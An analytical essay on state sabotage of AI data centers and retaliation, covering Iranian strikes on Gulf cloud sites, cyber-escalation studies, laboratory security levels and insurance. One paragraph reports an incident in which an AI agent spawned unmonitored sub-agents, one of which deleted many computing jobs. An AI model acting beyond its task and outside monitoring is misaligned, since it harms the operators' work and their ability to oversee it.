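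Amazon announced on September 15 that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes a similar statement about one of the three UAE zones. Amazon was still trying to recover the other two, although the March strikes had impaired only two of the three. The third may have depended on equipment it shared with the others.

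Amazon did not say how much data it had lost. Most customers had moved to other regions before the losses became permanent, often using backups. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its systems "are designed to withstand".

Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least eight months after the region went down. An AI laboratory could lose its lead during a delay that long, even if it had kept copies of its model weights.

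### Who pays for the damage

Amazon gave its customers free use of the UAE region for all of March, but its share price rose about 3 percent after the first strikes. Abuwasel reports that analysts expected frightened customers to pay for extra copies in other regions.

Insurance may be a bigger problem for new projects. Ordinary property policies often exclude acts of war. CNN reports that the cost of insuring data centers has risen sharply and that some insurers refuse to cover certain risks. One analyst, quoted by Reuters, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy. The comparison understates the cost of the attack, since Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at targets of all kinds in the UAE, but an insurer still has to worry about the few that get through.

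The owners are unlikely to recover the money from Iran. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut in 1898 during its war with Spain. The British company that owned the cables received nothing, because the tribunal considered the cutting a legitimate act of war. He also expects courts in the region to make cloud companies refund their customers. In 2017 Dubai's highest court ruled against an operator that had canceled a charter flight when a war closed Saudi airspace, holding that such disruption was foreseeable.

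### OpenAI's plans and the Gulf's AI investments

The Gulf states hoped to become the world's third center of AI, after the United States and China. In May 2025 the UAE announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion, with the first 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026. CNN's figure of $500 billion is for the whole Stargate venture. The cluster was not yet running when Iran threatened it, so a strike would have deprived OpenAI of future computing power without destroying a model in training.

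OpenAI expected to take a fifth of the campus, or 1 gigawatt. By mid-September it had not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and the deal seemed to have stalled. But that month OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" with the UAE, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned. Both accounts can be true, because builders can finish the first buildings before a tenant signs. The war may have made OpenAI cautious, but a lease this large could also be late for commercial reasons.

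The UAE is rethinking the design of its US-backed AI hub after Iranian attacks. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, says the government will probably replace the single campus with a network of sites across the country. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, officials are also considering interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and rooms inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a decision or what the changes would cost.

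Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the redesign as an Iranian victory. It relies on the same Reuters report, which describes only likely changes and doesn't say that the UAE is giving up the project. Still, Iran apparently made the UAE consider a more expensive design, even though it never hit the site.

Other companies are still building. Amazon and Microsoft said in August that they would open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi. So far the companies have been harder to scare than Doug Madory, an internet analyst, suggested when he compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting two scares off the others. Some expect the war to end and want the Gulf's money, and better defenses may be cheaper than starting again elsewhere.

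Construction that began before the war is weak evidence, though, because a company that has already spent heavily on a site has reason to finish it. A better test would be whether companies sign new contracts as large as OpenAI's while Iran is still threatening them.

### Open war, ordinary cloud services and American soil

All of these strikes took place during the war or in the confrontation that followed its ceasefires. The attackers had already decided to bomb each other's territory, so striking a data center was a smaller step than it would be in peacetime. Iran also announced most of its strikes, which made them easier to attribute than covert sabotage.

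Iran was not competing to build the most advanced AI, and it had no lead to recover by delaying OpenAI or Amazon. Its attacks therefore can't show how a government would behave if it thought a rival's next model might decide the balance of power. Except for the strike on Sharif University, the known strikes hit general cloud facilities or a bank's systems. A large AI data center would be easier to hit and more expensive to lose. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, well above the UAE's figure for Stargate.

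Nobody has reported an Iranian strike on a data center in the United States. Rezaei threatened only sites in the Middle East. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) counts about 115 data centers in the six Gulf states. Distance may explain the lack of strikes on US soil better than restraint, because Iran's drones can reach Abu Dhabi but not Virginia.

i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American intelligence agencies thought, in a preliminary assessment, that Iran was probably behind a July cyberattack on more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. If they were right, Iran was willing to attack civilian systems inside the United States during the war, and it may have left American data centers alone because they were better defended than small-town water systems.

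## Whether exchanges in kind stay limited

The strikes on data centers in 2026 can't show whether retaliation in kind would start a war, because the war had already begun. Surveys and wargames test this more directly, since researchers can change one detail of an attack and see whether people respond differently. Israel and Iran exchanged cyberattacks in 2020, five years before they fought an open war.

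### Whether people retaliate less against a cyberattack

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans how their country should respond to an attack on critical infrastructure. Some people read about a cyberattack, others about an airstrike or a nuclear attack, and the damage varied. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 percent were willing to retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was an airstrike and 62 percent if it was a nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider published these results on the politics site Good Authority, shortly before the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

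The difference is real but modest, and two in five participants were still ready to bomb another country over a cyberattack. The participants came from an online labor market, so they may not represent Americans as a whole. The reason for the difference is also uncertain. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may not be able to imagine a cyberattack killing thousands, in which case the difference could disappear if such an attack happened. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of support for retaliation, notes that people's psychological reactions to cyberterrorism are much like their reactions to conventional terrorism.

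Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans support retaliation in kind for cyberattacks. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to see which ones matter. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, people wanted the harshest retaliation when an attack caused deaths, but they responded to billions of dollars in damage as they did to several deaths. Whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military mattered less. A cyberattack that ruined a large AI cluster could easily cost billions, so the public might demand a severe response even if nobody was hurt.

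### Wargames with and without cyber options

For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. Some versions of the crisis included a cyberattack, and only some respondents could choose a cyber response. Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, chosen by 9.9 percent of Americans, 15.8 percent of Russians and 5.5 percent of Israelis. About half of the Americans wanted a proportional response.

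Outside Russia, neither the cyberattack nor the cyber options made much difference to how many people wanted to escalate. The survey is therefore weaker evidence that cyberattacks calm a crisis than that they don't make people more warlike. But cyber options did change which measures Americans chose. Of the Americans without these options, 110 chose a show of military force, compared with 66 of those who had them.

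*How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) reports clearer effects from wargames. Players who had cyber options used them in place of harsher measures, while players without them turned to conventional escalation whether or not a cyberattack had started the crisis. Two of these researchers also ran an exercise with 400 people, about half of them students and a third of them soldiers or officials. When the rival had not used cyberattacks, 57 of 100 players with cyber options initially wanted to calm the crisis, compared with 28 of 100 without them. When the rival had used cyberattacks, the two groups were almost the same, at 41 with cyber options and 44 without, although the players with cyber options later chose milder measures overall.

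That last result is the most relevant to retaliation for sabotage. It suggests that being able to hit back with malware may keep an attacked government from doing something worse, though it won't make the government more forgiving. Critics of retaliation in kind tend to overlook this argument for having a cyber response available.

An important weakness of the experiments is that most record what one side chooses but not how the other side reacts. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the US government, calls the early claims that cyber operations calm crises "extrapolations rather than direct findings", because the studies weren't designed to test them. Valeriano was also cautious, writing in *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* (2020) that experts knew very little about patterns of escalation in cyberspace.

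*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) tested threats more directly. In their game Tantalus, 1,090 players chose an action, heard any threats from the others and could then change their minds. Over 394 games, threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional attacks, but players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack. Threats to retaliate by cyberattack worked less well than nuclear threats. A government could therefore probably deter some sabotage by threatening to retaliate, although a threat to use malware might not be its most effective one.

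Players can also trust their own hacking too much. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players and found that fear of being hacked did not push them to use nuclear weapons first. But players confident in their own cyberweapons planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. A government that overestimated its malware might likewise attempt a bigger reprisal against an AI project than it could control.

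### Games about AI rivals

Few games other than MIRI's small set of exercises have dealt with sabotage of AI projects. In those exercises, both sides carried on despite secret sabotage.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies, and reports that races between the players were destabilizing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and within an hour the United States and China were close to a showdown. No one had sabotaged anything, so a lawful measure can apparently be dangerous too. But the moderator set those odds, so the result may reflect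 the game designers' assumptions more than China's likely behavior.

More recent exercises have concentrated on how to withstand an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a "robot insurgency". Participants gave priority to faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained to imitate Beijing attacked American logistics systems. *Red Kraken* recommends that future exercises vary the warning time and the risk of escalation. None of these games can replace an experiment in which some teams suffer AI sabotage and others suffer comparable damage to something else.

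### Israel and Iran in 2020

On April 24, 2020, hackers attacked computers that controlled water and sewage facilities in Israel. According to Al-Monitor (2020), they tried to take over chlorine controls, some pumps and the national water authority's command center, but only disabled a few pumps for several minutes. Experts suspected Iran. Press reports collected in Steinbrecher's *Israel's water facilities attack (2020)* said six facilities were affected and suggested that the attack could have made hundreds of people ill. According to The New Arab, Israeli officials considered the attack a serious escalation because it targeted civilian infrastructure.

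Fifteen days later, a cyberattack hit the Shahid Rajaee terminal at Bandar Abbas, Iran's largest port. It caused miles-long traffic jams on the roads to the port and left dozens of loaded container ships waiting offshore. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel reportedly linked to cyberattack on Iranian port* relays the main source, a Washington Post article in which a US official with access to classified files said that Israel was believed to be responsible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Disruption of operations at Shahid Rajaee Port* (2020) also classifies the attack as Israeli retaliation.

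Neither government admitted its part. Iran took two days to acknowledge the disruption, and the head of its ports organization then said the hackers had not reached the organization's own systems, according to Maritime Professional's *Israel Linked to Cyberattack on Iranian Port* (2020). Playing down the damage made it easier for Iran not to retaliate.

If the press accounts are right, Israel matched the method and the general type of target, civilian infrastructure, but hit a different industry and did more visible damage than it had suffered. It may have been responding to what the water attack could have done, since too much chlorine in drinking water is far worse than a few idle pumps. A government that caught malware just before it could destroy a training cluster would also have to choose whether to respond to the actual damage or the intended damage, and the attacker might see a response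 to the intended damage as an escalation.

The exchange did not lead to war in 2020, but the attacks continued. Israel's water authority reported two more attacks, both minor, that summer. In October 2021 a cyberattack disrupted fuel stations across Iran, and an Iranian official blamed Israel and the United States. Israel and Iran seem to have limited the harm from each attack without agreeing to stop.

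### Bank Sepah and Nobitex in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025. Four days later a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at the state-owned Bank Sepah, which it accused of financing Iran's military. Customers had trouble using their accounts and cash machines. The next day the group attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and destroyed about $90 million by moving it to addresses that nobody could unlock.

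Predatory Sparrow presents itself as an independent group, but many researchers and Israeli news organizations link it to Israel, which hasn't confirmed a connection. The attacks weren't clearly retaliation in kind, since Iran was mainly attacking Israel with missiles and drones. They also didn't start the war, which was already under way. They show that a state at war may drop limits it had previously kept. The Nobitex attack permanently destroyed assets, while the earlier port attack had delayed cargo for days.

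### How secrecy, recovery and slow preparation limit an exchange

Many officials once expected cyberattacks to escalate quickly. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) quotes American intelligence and military leaders who warned Congress in 2017 that both sides in a crisis would have an incentive to strike first. Erica Lonergan, in an Atlantic Council discussion, says that expert opinion has only recently begun to shift away from this view. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as escalating within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. Researchers usually attribute this to the secrecy of cyberattacks, their temporary effects and the time they take to prepare.

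A government that suffers a secret attack can ignore it or respond quietly, without voters demanding more. It could do so after a spoiled training run if the company kept silent. This would be much harder if the attack destroyed a cluster, because customers would lose service and investors would want an explanation. If employees died, their families and the press would ask who was responsible, and leaders who said nothing would look weak or dishonest.

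Restraint is also easier when an attack does damage that can be undone than when it kills people. Israel got its pumps working again within minutes, and a laboratory with a saved copy of its model might lose only a few days. Destroyed chips take longer to replace, though a government could give the laboratory other companies' chips.

The time needed to prepare a cyberattack can either restrain retaliation or make escalation more likely. Hackers usually need weeks or months to get into a well-guarded network, which gives governments time to calm down. Using that access also tends to expose it. This is a substantial drawback in an AI race, because a state that sabotages a rival's laboratory may lose its best view of how close the rival is to a breakthrough. But a state that expects sabotage has reason to get into its rival's clusters in advance, and it could then retaliate within hours. A state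 that hasn't prepared might turn to missiles because they are ready, much as players without cyber options turned to conventional measures.

Entering a rival's networks in advance to prepare for an attack is itself risky. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that earlier studies found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, but warns that a state discovering an intruder in its networks might expect a serious attack and strike first. The state might also mistake ordinary spying for such preparation. This mistake seems especially likely at AI laboratories because they are obvious targets for spies.

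AI may weaken some of these limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) identifies three characteristics that have kept most cyber operations from having strategic effects, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If AI systems shorten the preparation for an operation from months to days, governments will have less time to reconsider.

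### Why past restraint may not last

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the danger of cyberattacks depends on how tense relations already are. In fairly peaceful times, cyberattacks release pressure by giving leaders a way to respond without killing anyone. For example, after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, Russia responded with denial-of-service attacks and economic threats instead of military force. In a severe crisis, whoever uses the same weapons first can gain an advantage. They call this reversal the "escalation inversion". They also point out that state cyberattacks have grown more harmful over time and are getting closer to causing deaths and major destruction. States that have shown restraint so far may therefore not do so after a more damaging attack.

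The low number of escalations may also depend partly on how people classify events. In May 2019, after an attempted cyberattack, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and airstrikes, so one researcher might count the bombing as escalation from a cyberattack and another as part of the fighting. Similarly, a study of Israel and Iran that ended in 2024 would record years of limited cyberattacks, while one that ended in 2025 would also include a war. The cyberattacks probably had little to do with that war, which was mainly about Iran's nuclear program, but they didn't prevent it.

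The stakes in an AI race could be much higher than in these disputes. Neither Israel nor Iran thought that losing a port for a few days would let the other dominate it permanently. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) shares MAIM's premise that a state falling behind may feel justified in attacking. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the US government to prepare for threats of physical attack, including nuclear strikes, from a nuclear-armed adversary that thinks an American project is close to a decisive advantage.

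This fear makes waiting seem more dangerous. Suppose officials believe that an immediate reprisal would add 10 percentage points to the chance of war. In an ordinary dispute, they would lose little by waiting for better evidence, so they wait. But if they believe that waiting would add 20 points to the chance of losing the AI race, and that losing would be as bad as a war, they have reason to strike now. The experiments with invented territorial disputes don't test this situation. It may not arise if Chinese leaders share the gradual view of the race that Mazarr describes.

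When covert sabotage delays a laboratory by days or weeks and injures nobody, the evidence favors the view that a matching cyber response would stay limited, at least outside a severe crisis. It gives little reason to expect the sabotage to stop. A cyberattack that permanently destroys a cluster or kills people is more like a physical strike, and the record of cyber restraint is of little use in predicting whether the response would stay limited.

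### When the response is a physical strike

Physical exchanges can stay limited too, but usually because the governments visibly try to end them. After Iran's missile and drone attack in April 2024, Israel responded with a small strike near Isfahan, and Iran played it down. In June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but it gave advance warning and no one died. A ceasefire followed the next day.

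The second case more closely resembles an attack on an AI project, because the United States had hit a program that Iran considered vital. It also shows that such a pause can be short, since the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months later. Iran was much weaker than the United States and had good reason to stop in 2025, whereas China would have less reason to settle for a token response after losing its best cluster.

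Before retaliating against a data center, a government could warn the staff there to leave, as Iran did before its missile attack. The warning would save lives, and the strike could still destroy the chips, since nobody can move thousands of them in a few hours. But the warning would give the other side time to prepare its air defenses or strike first.

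## Whether privately owned Western AI firms are softer targets

Before retaliating in kind, a government has to consider which side would lose more if the exchange continued. American officials might fear that the United States would, because its AI projects belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and have no armed forces. Whether those companies are softer targets depends on the sense of "soft". A target may be soft because it is easy to damage, because its loss would hurt the country more than a similar loss would hurt the rival, or because an attacker expects to get away with hitting it. These don't always go together. For example, a poorly guarded cluster is easy to wreck, but losing it does little harm if the country has nine others like it.

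### Companies on both sides

China's leading AI developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and the start-up Moonshot, are companies, like their Western counterparts, so the contrast between a private West and a state-run rival is only partly right. The Chinese state is more prominent as an owner of buildings and chips, through local governments and state telecom operators.

How much of China's AI computing power the state owns is unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts all chips sold to companies based in China into one category and notes that this doesn't mean the government owns them. China's total is also uncertain. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's frontier computing power and China 15 percent. That is almost three times China's share in Epoch AI's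 count of chips by owner. The figures may not conflict, because the bank counts by country and includes only frontier computing. The difference matters to anyone planning a reprisal, because destroying 1 percent of the world's total would eliminate about a fifteenth of China's computing power on the bank's figures and about a fifth on Epoch AI's.

The five largest American owners of AI computing power held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. xAI is the only specialist AI developer that Epoch AI lists among the major owners. Most of xAI's competitors depend on the companies they rent computing power from for at least part of their physical security.

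Private ownership also affects how much a country spends on security. Suppose a program costing $400 million would save a laboratory $250 million in expected losses and save the rest of the country another $1 billion. The country would gain, but the laboratory would lose money and might well refuse. Sony's security chief reasoned similarly before the 2014 attack. A government can change this incentive with subsidies or rules, and a Chinese state operator with a tight budget may need them too.

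### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs), the most widely used scale for comparing laboratories' defenses. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
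| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers, who may run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked for frontier AI companies. It called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

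Engineers from AI companies, government and data center operators are now trying to make SL5 possible. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets a target of 2028 or 2029. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That could still be too slow for a laboratory that waits for a crisis, since Wildeford and Delaney estimated the United States' lead over China at about six months.

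Laboratories don't publish full assessments of their own security levels. In *Security*, a talk by one of the task force's leaders, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few might have started on SL4, and others were well behind. More recently, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at SL3. Both estimates come from outsiders, but Anthropic has said something similar about itself. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's 186-page document, its protections are designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer could stop them either.

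Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels based on what a model can do: a strengthened SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its AI research teams. The company says its security may be better than these minimums. But a laboratory that followed the recommendations exactly would not need to resist ordinary state operations until it could automate AI research. By then, according to the theory of mutual sabotage, rivals would already want to attack it.

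Google also thinks that high security does society little good unless the whole industry adopts it. That is a reasonable concern about theft, because a thief who fails at one laboratory can try another. It is less convincing for sabotage, because a well-guarded laboratory can keep working after an attacker has wrecked a careless competitor, so its country still has a frontier project.

### Protection against damage

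RAND's levels cover the theft of model weights, and its study excludes damage to models and computers. Many measures help against both, such as limiting who can reach a system and watching what they do, but the two aims sometimes conflict. To prevent theft, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a few closely controlled systems, while a company worried about destruction would want more copies, stored far apart. At SL5, RAND would also put security ahead of keeping a service running, so repairs after sabotage might take longer. A laboratory at SL4 could therefore be better protected against theft than one at SL2 but would not necessarily recover from sabotage faster.

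Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as China catches up, because a country with equally good models has less to steal and more to gain from delaying its rival. Once AI systems do much of the research, she argues, a laboratory that loses even a few days or weeks might never regain its position, although nobody knows how long a delay that would take. While China is still behind, its developers may have a reason to refrain from sabotage. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models. If the accusation is true, these companies benefit when American models improve, and sabotage would deprive them of a source of progress.

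Employees and suppliers can get past defenses that stop outsiders. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but took no weights and never entered the company's main networks. Using a model without permission is much less serious than being able to damage it.

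*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another incident at the company that was closer to sabotage, although Anthropic thinks it was an accident. An employee gave an AI agent a loosely defined task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so staff learned about them only because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the deletion. If a foreign saboteur had deleted the jobs, investigators would have had just as little evidence.

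Better protection against insiders would slow research. Thiergart says American laboratories rely heavily on foreign engineers, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. She also thinks that dividing staff into groups that can't share information, as secret government programs do, would reduce productivity too much. Insights about research methods are especially hard to contain because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND has extended its five security levels to cover them. Thieves who obtain these insights can also use them to plan sabotage. A state laboratory might find it easier to vet and separate its staff, but in a close race these measures would slow it just as much.

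American developers are trying to improve their security. Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security upgrades by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years. By October it had built test environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had done less to protect them physically. It added data center protection to its goals only that month, as construction of its own sites accelerated. Until recently, its landlords had handled most of that protection.

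### Visible sites and slow repairs

Large AI data centers are hard to hide in any country, and American companies announce many of their sites to attract investors and customers. Outsiders can study Chinese sites too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, for example, lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data center at Horinger. Learning which building is training the most important model is much harder, and American companies probably reveal more about that than Chinese companies do.

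Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put AI data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. This is sensible, but it could also make a missile strike easier to order, because the attacker would have less reason to fear the response to mass civilian deaths.

Power equipment may be the slowest part of a site to replace. In 2024, buyers waited about 18 months to four years for large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between the grid and its users. The United States imports most of its large transformers, and China is the world's biggest producer. If each country lost the same equipment, an American site might be without power for longer than a Chinese one. Spare transformers and on-site generators would reduce this disadvantage.

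The harm from an attack on a power supply depends heavily on spare capacity. In 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at a private utility's substation near San Jose, California. Repairs cost more than $15 million and took almost a month, and police had still made no arrests a decade later. But the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity. A data center that uses as much electricity as a city would be harder to supply from elsewhere.

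### What outsiders know about Chinese defenses

China has had serious security failures of its own. In 2022 someone offered to sell police records on about a billion people, taken from a poorly protected database in Shanghai. In 2024 a large collection of internal documents leaked from I-Soon, a private company that hacked foreign targets for Chinese security agencies. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys.

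The Shanghai database belonged to the state, and the other two failures happened at private companies, so state ownership did not guarantee good security. But none of these cases shows how well a guarded training cluster would resist sabotage. China has compulsory security rules, including a scheme that sorts networks into five grades of protection, but the Shanghai police's failure shows that rules are weak evidence of what operators do in practice.

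Comparing the number of known failures would exaggerate American weakness, because Anthropic told the public about its contractors and its runaway agent, while Chinese developers publish much less about their security. Even Anthropic withholds a lot. It lists ten measures protecting its model weights and admits to limitations in six, but readers of the public version can't tell which six.

The available evidence suggests that American laboratories couldn't reliably stop a determined operation by a leading state. There is no good evidence that Chinese laboratories could either. American officials may know more from their own spying, which would help them, but not the public, judge a threat to retaliate.

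### When the easier target is worth less

A target that is easy to damage may still be a poor choice for an attacker. Suppose state A has ten equal AI sites, and any attack on one of them has a 60 percent chance of destroying it. State B has only two equal sites, which it guards better, so an attack on one has a 30 percent chance of success. The expected loss from an attack is the share of capacity at the site multiplied by the chance of success:

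- For A, 10% × 0.6 = 6% of its capacity.
- For B, 50% × 0.3 = 15% of its capacity.

B's sites are twice as hard to destroy, but on average B loses two and a half times as much of its capacity in a single attack. The comparison changes if the attacker can hit every site.

| | State A (ten sites) | State B (two sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from one attack | 6% | 15% |
| Expected loss if the attacker hits every site once | 60% | 30% |
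| Chance of losing every site in that case | 0.6% | 9% |

Weak defenses therefore hurt A most in a long campaign. A single reprisal is a greater threat to B. B is also more likely to lose everything in a long campaign, because an attacker would need ten operations to hit all of A's sites, and the first few would probably alert the rest.

These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If all ten of A's sites ran the same vulnerable software, one piece of malware might spread to them all. A's expected loss from a single operation would then be 60 percent of its capacity. This is a concern for the United States because a few large cloud companies run most of its AI computing and tend to use common software across their sites. A missile strike doesn't spread that way, although one strike can disrupt several data centers that share a power supply.

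Percentages also don't show the size of each program. If A starts with 75 units of computing power and B with 15, as in the bank's figures, A loses an average of 4.5 units per attack, twice B's average of 2.25. But if each suffers one average attack, A goes from having 5 times B's computing power to having about 5.5 times. An American government that cared most about its relative lead might accept such an exchange, but the companies that paid for the 4.5 units would be less happy with it.

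A single laboratory can face a much greater risk than the country as a whole. Suppose A's best laboratory trains its models at only one of the ten sites. An attacker that knows which site it uses has a 60 percent chance of stopping that laboratory, even though the expected loss for the country is still 6 percent. A would then need to move the laboratory to another site quickly. Private ownership makes this harder, because the other sites may belong to competitors that have promised the space to customers. The US president can order companies to give priority to work needed for national defense, but they might argue over compensation or challenge the order in court. Beijing could probably overrule Chinese companies more easily.

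### Location, concentration and dependence

The Iran war suggests that location can matter more than ownership. Amazon owns data centers in both the Gulf and Virginia, but only those in the Gulf were within range of Iran's drones.

Competition between private companies can spread a country's frontier AI across several targets. If an attacker destroyed OpenAI's main cluster, Google and Anthropic would still have frontier models. A government that merged its laboratories into one national project could guard it better, but an attacker would then know exactly what to hit. China plans a national network under two state telecom companies. Its many sites would limit the damage from one missile, but common management might help malware spread.

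Losing American data centers would probably do more harm because banks, hospitals and government agencies rely on the same cloud companies as AI developers. China's large cloud companies also serve many customers, and China may have less AI capacity to spare. North Korea is less exposed to retaliation in kind than either country. After it attacked Sony, for example, it had no comparable studio to lose.

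Private ownership is therefore a weakness mainly when it leads a company to spend too little on security or prevents quick reallocation after an attack. A site's vulnerability to missiles depends far more on its location and air defenses than on who owns it. Common software and poor access controls, which state operators can also have, matter more than ownership in a malware attack.

### Who defends a private data center

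An American company pays for its own guards, fences and network security. Federal agencies offer some help, but they don't usually guard a private company's network day to day. If hackers attack, the FBI can investigate, and the government's cybersecurity agency can offer advice. The NSA shares some intelligence about threats, especially with companies that work for the military. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also proposed a center where companies and agencies would exchange warnings about AI security. Only the armed forces could protect a site against missiles, and they have many other places to defend.

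An American AI company can't lawfully hack its attacker in return. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, with no exception for self-defense. Members of Congress proposed a limited exception in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither bill became law. Critics feared that companies would hit the wrong computers, since attackers often work through innocent people's machines. A company's reprisal could also draw its government into a conflict the government hadn't chosen. Federal law also treats drones as aircraft, so the owner of a data center generally may not shoot one down.

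Under these bans, the government can still retaliate against an attacker, but the company depends on officials who may be slow or may care more about a trade deal. The practical disadvantage compared with China is probably small, since Chinese law also forbids unauthorized hacking. A Chinese state operator may get its government's attention sooner, but Google could reach the White House with little trouble.

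Companies with data centers abroad rely on the host government to protect them. Hickey and colleagues warn that in a war the host might fail to protect a data center, restrict access to it or seize it for emergency use. Many investment treaties require the host to take reasonable care to protect foreign companies' property, and an American company may be able to bring a claim before an international tribunal. But national security exceptions can defeat the claim, and even a successful one would bring only money, probably too late to help the company in the AI race.

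Governments could use their influence over construction to improve security before an attack. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity, or exemptions from some building rules, to companies that reach a certain security level. This would suit AI developers because they often want power and permits more urgently than cash.

### When insurers refuse to pay

War exclusions in insurance policies can leave a private owner to pay for all the damage. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after NotPetya, but its property insurers argued that the Russian attack was an act of war. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion didn't apply, because its wording concerned military action. The two sides settled in early 2024, more than six years after the attack.

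From March 2023 Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. This exclusion probably wouldn't apply to the loss of one laboratory, but it might apply to an operation against several cloud companies. A drone or missile strike would normally fall under the older war exclusions in property policies.

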